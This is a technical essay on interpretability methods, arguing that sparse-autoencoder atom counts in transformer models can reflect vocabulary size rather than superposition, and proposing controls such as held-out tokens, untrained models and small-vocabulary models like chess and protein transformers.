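A dictionary tested on the same tokens it was fitted to can score higher by memorising them. With 8,630 atoms, it could store 8,630 tokens exactly and ignore the rest, which would explain about 17 percent of the variance in any table with vectors of equal length. The same dictionary would explain 2 percent on new tokens from a featureless table. With 6,144 atoms and 20 active, the variance explained in a featureless table would fall from at least a third on the fitted tokens to about a quarter on new ones.

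We can avoid this by fitting the atoms on 90 percent of the tokens, then holding them fixed while finding strengths for the other 10 percent. Different spellings of a word should go in the same part of the split, or the test will include near-copies of tokens the dictionary has already fitted. The controls need the same split. A dictionary is evidence for shared features if it beats the simpler explanations on held-out tokens by a clearly larger margin in the trained table than in the covariance-matched control.

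Repeating the fit from different random starts tests whether the data determine the atoms. If two sets of 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions were unrelated, each atom's best match in the other set would have an overlap of only about 0.14, so overlaps of 0.7 or more are not accidental.

The choice of algorithm affects this test. Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only the random seed changes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts them with classical dictionary learning, whose solutions are often the same from run to run, in theory and in practice. Sparse autoencoders are popular mainly because they can handle very large numbers of vectors, which is no advantage for a table of 50,257 rows. Mendel suggests using full basis pursuit on the embedding instead. This method solves for the strengths directly,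 whereas an autoencoder estimates them in a single pass through a small network.

He also suggests measuring the error at different points in training. If token vectors are sums of a few features plus noise, the error should shrink as training reduces the noise. If it levels off well above zero, the embedding may contain structure that sparse sums don't capture, such as features arranged in circles. The untrained table can serve as one of the controls, since it has the same V and d but no learned features. The dictionary size and number of active atoms must stay fixed, because changing either would also change the error.

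Even a small reconstruction error may hide the loss of something the model uses. Templeton rebuilt word vectors from an average of 20 active atoms and tested them on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Accuracy was 88 percent with the original vectors, 33 percent with the rebuilt ones, and 83 percent with vectors rebuilt from about 127 active atoms. On a simpler task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the 20-atom version lowered accuracy only from 85 to 83 percent.

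For a transformer, the corresponding test is to put the rebuilt token vectors back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. If the table is tied, replacing the input and output copies separately is useful because a small error might matter little at lookup but change the ranking of similar tokens at the output. The low-rank, single-atom and 768-atom versions should go through the same test, since the version with the smallest squared error may not best preserve the model's predictions.

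## Testing for superposition where the token count cannot explain the result

After the first layer of a transformer, the same token has a different vector in almost every sentence, so a dictionary for the residual stream is fitted to far more than V vectors. Such dictionaries usually have many more atoms than dimensions, and researchers can describe many of the atoms in a few words. This may not be direct evidence that m exceeds d, because every vector also carries the identity of the current token, and most of the interpretable atoms may simply represent tokens.

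### Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the residual stream at one layer, which gives one vector of d numbers per position. The SAE processes each vector x in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for each of m atoms, c_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j), where e_j is a learned direction and b_j a learned number.
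2. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x' = b + Σ_j c_j a_j, where a_j is the direction of atom j and b is a learned offset.

Training adjusts all of these to reduce |x − x'|² + λ Σ_j c_j |a_j|. The factor |a_j| serves the same purpose as the earlier rule that every atom has length 1. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active at a position, and they explained at least 65 percent of the variance. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the atoms never fired in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million in use. The best number of atoms grew as a power of the computing budget, so the size of a dictionary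 partly reflects how much computing was available to train it.

The influence of the vocabulary is easier to see if we split each vector into two parts:

x = μ_t + r

Here μ_t is the average vector at this layer over all positions where the current token is t, and r is what the context adds. There are V of these averages, and an SAE can lower its error by giving the common ones their own atoms, as a dictionary for the embedding table can. With 12,288 atoms for GPT-2 small, or 16 per dimension, one atom per token would cover about 88 percent of text if a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. Every atom would have a perfect short description, such as "the token *Hello*", and the analyst would report 12,288 interpretable atoms in 768 dimensions, having found only tokens.

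### Giving the tokens their own table

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the atoms in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, mostly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent rebuild common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, more than halfway through the network, 76 percent of the atoms responded to at least one token shown without context.

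That 76 percent is an upper limit on how many atoms represent token identities, because atoms for broader features can also respond to single tokens. An atom for jazz would respond to the single token " jazz", and an atom for plurals would respond to thousands of single tokens. But in larger dictionaries each atom responded strongly to fewer tokens, as expected if many of the extra atoms represented individual tokens. A minority of the layer 8 atoms responded to none of the 212,000 most common strings of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found the meanings of these atoms more interesting.

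They then changed the SAE so that it no longer needed atoms for tokens:

x' = b + Σ_j c_j a_j + L_t

L_t is a learned vector for the current token t, taken from a table with V rows. It starts as the vector the model produces at t when the text contains only a beginning marker and t. The encoder works as before.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active atoms. Fewer than 5 percent of their atoms responded to any single token. The table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, a larger model with 2,048 dimensions. Replacing the model's vectors in layers 12, 16 and 20 with rebuilt ones raised its prediction loss by 4.5, 5.5 and 12.1 percent respectively with the table, compared with 7.6, 8.1 and 15.5 percent with ordinary TopK SAEs. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more training.

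The researchers also scored 20 atoms from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE each atom came from. On a scale of complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), TopK SAEs averaged 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. The researchers call this result preliminary because the sample is small.

In the forum thread *Do you have a dictionary-size to CE-added plot?*, one reader objected that the table might help only because it adds V more directions. The researcher who had trained the SAEs replied that a version with the table and 8 atoms per dimension beat an ordinary SAE with 64. If both were for GPT-2 small, the first had 6,144 atoms plus 50,257 table rows and the second had 49,152 atoms, so they had similar numbers of directions. The comparison is flawed on both sides, because a bug had kept the table at its starting values and the larger SAE was still improving when its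 training ended.

The table shows that knowing the current token makes the vectors easier to rebuild, but not that the remaining atoms are context features. Those atoms could still represent the previous token, a common pair of tokens, or the current token in one kind of text.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

An untrained transformer has the same vocabulary and width as a trained one but has learned no features of language. Thomas Heap and colleagues used this as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

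- the normal trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its parameters, matched to the trained ones in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- the original model before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent embedding

For each SAE, a language model described 100 atoms based on examples of text where they were active. Using only these descriptions, it then judged whether the marked places in other texts were where the atom was active. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while scores for the version with inconsistent embeddings were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

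The SAEs for Pythia 6.9B had 262,144 atoms, or 64 per dimension and about 5 per token in the vocabulary. A random network still gives every token a consistent vector, and its later layers transform that vector without erasing it, so an SAE can learn thousands of atoms that each respond reliably to one token. The last version's near-chance scores fit this explanation, because its inputs lacked token identity.

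Heap and colleagues found further support in how the atoms' activity was distributed over tokens. In the trained model, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, atoms mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The score for descriptions does not capture this difference, because a description such as "the token *Hello*" is as easy to check as "sarcasm".

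They also considered why random networks should have sparse structure at all. If the input vector is a sparse sum, x = Dz, where z lists the feature strengths and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random linear layer preserves whatever superposition its input has, because it changes the features' directions but not their strengths. If the features are token identities, z is a one-hot list and D holds the token vectors. In a second toy experiment, random networks with a non-linear layer made even Gaussian inputs easier to describe sparsely. The researchers leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing superposition dominates in transformers.

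They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones. In a 2023 study they cite, the same kind of score distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers well. But their result means the number of atoms with good descriptions can't be used as m unless an untrained control gives a much smaller number.

### Atoms that stay near a random start

A different control keeps the trained transformer and restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. Their main tests used layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms with about 160 active at a time. The "frozen decoder" version fixes the atoms' directions, the "frozen encoder" version fixes the directions that determine when atoms fire, and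 the "near-start" version lets each atom's direction change but keeps its overlap with its random start at 0.8 or more.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Near-start decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, same covariance as the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
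| Frozen decoder, evenly spread | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, evenly spread | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the most relevant atoms. Random guessing scores 0.50. The near-start SAE also did nearly as well as the fully trained one on automatic descriptions (0.88 versus 0.90).

Matching the data's covariance raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57 without training any atom's direction. The same effect is the reason to use a covariance-matched control when fitting a dictionary to the embedding table.

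The near-start atoms are not entirely random, because training can still turn them partway toward a feature. An atom that has an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction also has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If it starts perpendicular to a feature, it can therefore reach an overlap of 0.6 with that feature, about 29 times the typical overlap of random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is practically certain to miss any given feature, but they count only an overlap of 0.8 or more as a hit. When they set the minimum overlap with the starting direction to 0.95, which leaves a perpendicular part of about 0.31, variance explained fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68, while probing with one atom fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

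Automatic descriptions depend on when an atom fires, which the encoder determines. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to detect tokens or topics, so a high score is weak evidence about the atom's direction. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of atoms scored above 0.7.

Causal editing, the last column, separates token identities from attributes better than the other measures. Given "Paris is in France", the test replaces some of the atom strengths at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country but still output French as the language. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language. Replacing the whole identity of Paris with that of Tokyo would change both, and leaving the strengths alone would change neither, so either would score about 0.5. The frozen decoders scored barely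 above this, at 0.55 and 0.56, so fully random directions did not match the trained ones on this test.

Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that layer 12 is the informative case, because editing scores at the two other sites in the study (a later layer of Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B) were close to 0.5 for both trained and restricted SAEs. They also cite a 2025 study of GPT-2 small in which a frozen decoder gave much worse control over the model than a trained one on a well-understood task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Across all sites, Korznikov and colleagues found a significant advantage for full training in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

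They also tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active in each vector, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 atoms. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

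This test may be harder than finding features in a real model. Finding k active features out of m takes roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, which is about 101 for the artificial data, slightly more than the 100 available. For the Gemma dictionary it is about 980, well below the 2,304 available. These comparisons are rough because the formula omits a constant factor. But the artificial data did contain 32 features per dimension, and most of the SAEs missed nearly all of them, so an SAE's failure to find m features is weak evidence that a model has fewer.

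### Six levels of claim

Experiments on SAEs support several different conclusions about features. Shi and colleagues distinguish six:

1. **Representation:** some decoder predicts the feature from the internal vector better than a chosen predictor that doesn't use the vector.
2. **Accessibility:** a decoder from a stated class recovers the feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε.
3. **Identification:** the method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale.
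4. **Functional substitution:** the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its internal vector.
5. **Causal deployment:** changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed route.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the account correctly predicts internal and behavioural effects that researchers did not use to construct it.

Reaching a higher level does not imply reaching the lower ones. A researcher might successfully steer a model with a direction that mixes three features, which would be evidence for level 5 but not level 3. Showing superposition, as defined earlier by overlap and recovery, requires level 2 for more than d features and enough of level 3 to show that their directions overlap. Level 5 would also show that the model uses the features, but it does not establish superposition, because a network with only ten perpendicular features could reach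 level 5 for all ten.

Automatic descriptions don't quite fit this list because they show that someone can predict when an atom fires. That makes the atom understandable, but not necessarily a unit of the model.

### Removing what the token predicts

At the first level, the researcher chooses the predictor to beat. For a claim that doesn't depend on vocabulary size, the predictor should use the current token. The simplest way is to estimate μ_t from half of the text, subtract it from each vector in the other half, and fit the SAE to the remainders. The test should leave out rare tokens because their averages are unreliable.

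Subtracting the average also removes real features. "Plural" is present at nearly every occurrence of " cats", so most of its contribution goes into the average for " cats". The test therefore counts only features that vary with context, so a low count would not show that the model lacks others.

Context includes the preceding tokens, each of which can be any of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Dooms and Wilhelm found that running GPT-2 small on only the last three tokens generally approximates its internal vectors adequately. A stricter test could therefore subtract the vector from a three-token run instead of μ_t. The remainder would depend on context from before those three tokens, such as the topic or an open quotation.

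An even simpler test would use only vectors from positions where the current token is the same. Under the 1/r law, the most common token in GPT-2's vocabulary makes up about 9 percent of text, or some 44 million positions in 500 million tokens. If a decoder could recover more than 768 properties of the text from the vectors at those positions, the number of tokens could not explain the result, because the current token never changes. Fixing the two tokens before it as well would rule out common phrases as an explanation.

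Some published atoms already pass informal versions of these tests. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. No single token could account for all these responses, but the paper's main examples were selected for being easy to interpret, so they show that such features exist, not how many there are.

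An atom's connection with context does not by itself rule out an explanation based on tokens. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, recorded which of about 16,000 atoms in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. Atoms that fired in the same blocks also tended to have similar directions, and one large group was active mostly in code and mathematics. The agreement between grouping atoms by shared blocks and grouping them by direction was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. An SAE with one atom per token might well give a similar result, since programs are full of brackets and keywords that are rare in novels. Li and colleagues note that many atoms in early layers correspond to single tokens. Repeating the comparison after subtracting token averages would show how much of the pattern comes from the vocabulary.

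They also found that atoms for related contexts overlap more than random directions do, so they are further from perpendicular. Related words showed the same pattern in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues.

### Reading several features at once

Only one token identity is present at each position, so reading it back doesn't test interference. Context features can occur together, as when a sentence is in French, inside quotation marks and about football. To show that the model usefully stores more than d of these features, an experiment needs a decoder that reads them correctly when many are present.

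The number of features active at once matters a great deal, as the sums of ten and fifty token vectors showed earlier. The public dictionaries for GPT-2 small have about 70 atoms active at once in the later layers. If k = 70 out of m = 25,000 features with random directions were active at strength 1, about a dozen inactive features would have dot products with the summed vector above 1, the strength of the active features. A method that searches for a small set of active features could still succeed, because k log(m/k) is about 410, well below the model's 768 dimensions.

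The test also needs true values for the features, and these have to come from the text or some other independent source. Feature strengths from an SAE can't be used because they are calculated from x. Another decoder can recover them perfectly from x by repeating the encoder's calculation, even if the encoder's weights are random.

A study could proceed as follows:

1. Write down more than d properties that a program or a person can check in the text, and remove those that nearly duplicate each other.
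2. Choose positions where many of them hold together, and divide the documents into a training set and a test set.
3. Fit one decoder of a stated class to all the properties, and report the R² of each on the test set.
4. Do the same for a predictor that knows only the last few tokens, and for a decoder on an untrained model with the same V and d.

If more than d properties passed the threshold in the trained model, and few did in the controls, the result would support level 2 for a list that doesn't depend on V. Making a list of several thousand suitable properties is the hard part. If the list had fewer than d properties, each could have its own dimension, even if all of them scored perfectly.

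SAEs could suggest properties for the list, and they are more useful for this if their atoms recur across training runs with different random seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how often each atom recurs in GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 atoms, trained on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. Recurrence is some evidence for level 3, but token atoms can also recur, so the token controls are still needed.

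### Changing a direction and measuring the effect

*Scaling Monosemanticity* separates the claim that an atom's concept is present when the atom is active from the claim that changing the atom's strength has the relevant effect on the model's behaviour. To test the second claim, the researcher must intervene. They predict an effect, add or remove the atom's direction, and compare the result with the effect of a random direction of the same length.

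The test should use a prediction that doesn't follow from token identity alone. If adding the direction for " owl" produces more owls in the output, the unembedding matrix is enough to explain it. If a direction stands for "written in French", adding it should raise the probability of many different French words, and which French word becomes most likely should depend on the sentence. The Paris test similarly requires the country to change while the language stays the same.

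A successful intervention doesn't make the number of directions meaningful. In a 2026 report described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and others compute one direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary, so the vocabulary size sets the number of directions. Each is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most raises the chance of producing its token, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The researchers then swap the parts of two concept vectors that a few of these directions can describe. This put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5 percent. The parts swapped in the first case contained only about 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a typical concept vector.

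These results are evidence that the model uses the directions, at least in that task. But the researchers computed one direction per token, so the number of directions is V, which exceeds d. Treating that number as a measurement of m would repeat the original inference from vocabulary size, this time for the middle of the network.

Interventions can also show that a dictionary has too many atoms, many of them representing something the model barely uses. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues cite, an ordinary SAE used 593 atoms for a single direction with very high variance. Changing that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first position in the text. An SAE trained to preserve the model's behaviour used only 2 atoms for the same direction.

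### Models with fewer tokens than dimensions

Studying a model in which V is smaller than d also rules out the vocabulary explanation. The earlier eight-letter language shows that such a model could have many features in superposition, and board games provide trained examples. A chess transcript uses only letters for the columns and pieces, digits, and a few other symbols. A model that reads it one character at a time needs about 30 tokens, far fewer than the several hundred dimensions of even a small transformer. Othello has 60 squares where a player can move, so a model with one token per move also has a small vocabulary.

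Board games also provide independent labels, since a program can work out the true position from the moves. Karvonen and others used such labels in 2024 for transformers trained on chess and Othello transcripts. Shi and colleagues report results for chess, and the dictionaries tested include ones with 4,096 and 8,192 atoms. Coverage measures how well the best single atom detects each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Board reconstruction measures how well atoms recover the position in new games, using only atoms that were right at least 95 percent of the time in training.

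| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The untrained model scored far lower here than in the experiments on Pythia. A character such as "f" carries little information about the board, so atoms that detect single tokens are almost useless. The trained model must have combined many moves to represent the position, and the probes show that it held more of this information than the SAEs recovered.

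In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, so an atom can often match their positions without tracking the moves. As a further control, the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, and the score dropped to 0.01. Probes on an untrained model also scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player may still castle, because this depends on how long the game has lasted and on details of the transcript.

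These experiments are good evidence that the model represents the board, but they don't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. For a rough comparison, twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Removing the 32 that are impossible because pawns can't stand on the first or last row leaves 736. If a model were 512 dimensions wide and one decoder could read all 736, it would hold about 1.4 features per dimension with a vocabulary of only 30 tokens. The properties are also fairly sparse, since at most 32 are true at once.

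To support that conclusion, the study would have to report the score of every property, not only an average, leave out starting squares, and check how strongly the properties are correlated. The number of atoms in the dictionaries (4,096 or 8,192) can't replace this count, because the researchers chose it.

Tokens can still influence the result when the vocabulary is small. Thirty characters form 900 possible pairs and 27,000 possible triples. Only some of these occur in chess transcripts, but an SAE could still have more than 512 atoms for short strings, much as the GPT-2 dictionaries had atoms for pairs of tokens. The untrained control and the predictor based on the last few tokens are therefore necessary here too.

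The same applies to models of biological sequences and raw text. Proteins are built mainly from 20 amino acids, which form 8,000 strings of three. DNA has four bases, which form 4,096 strings of six, and a language model that reads bytes has 256 tokens. Proteins are especially promising because biologists have labelled many of them by experiment, for example with the places where they bind to other molecules. A study could check more than d of these labels against a protein model's internal vectors without relying on an SAE or a language model to identify the features. If it recovered them from the trained model but not from an untrained copy, a large vocabulary could not explain the superposition. If it recovered fewer than d, the small vocabulary would still rule out the token count as an explanation, but the study would not have established superposition.
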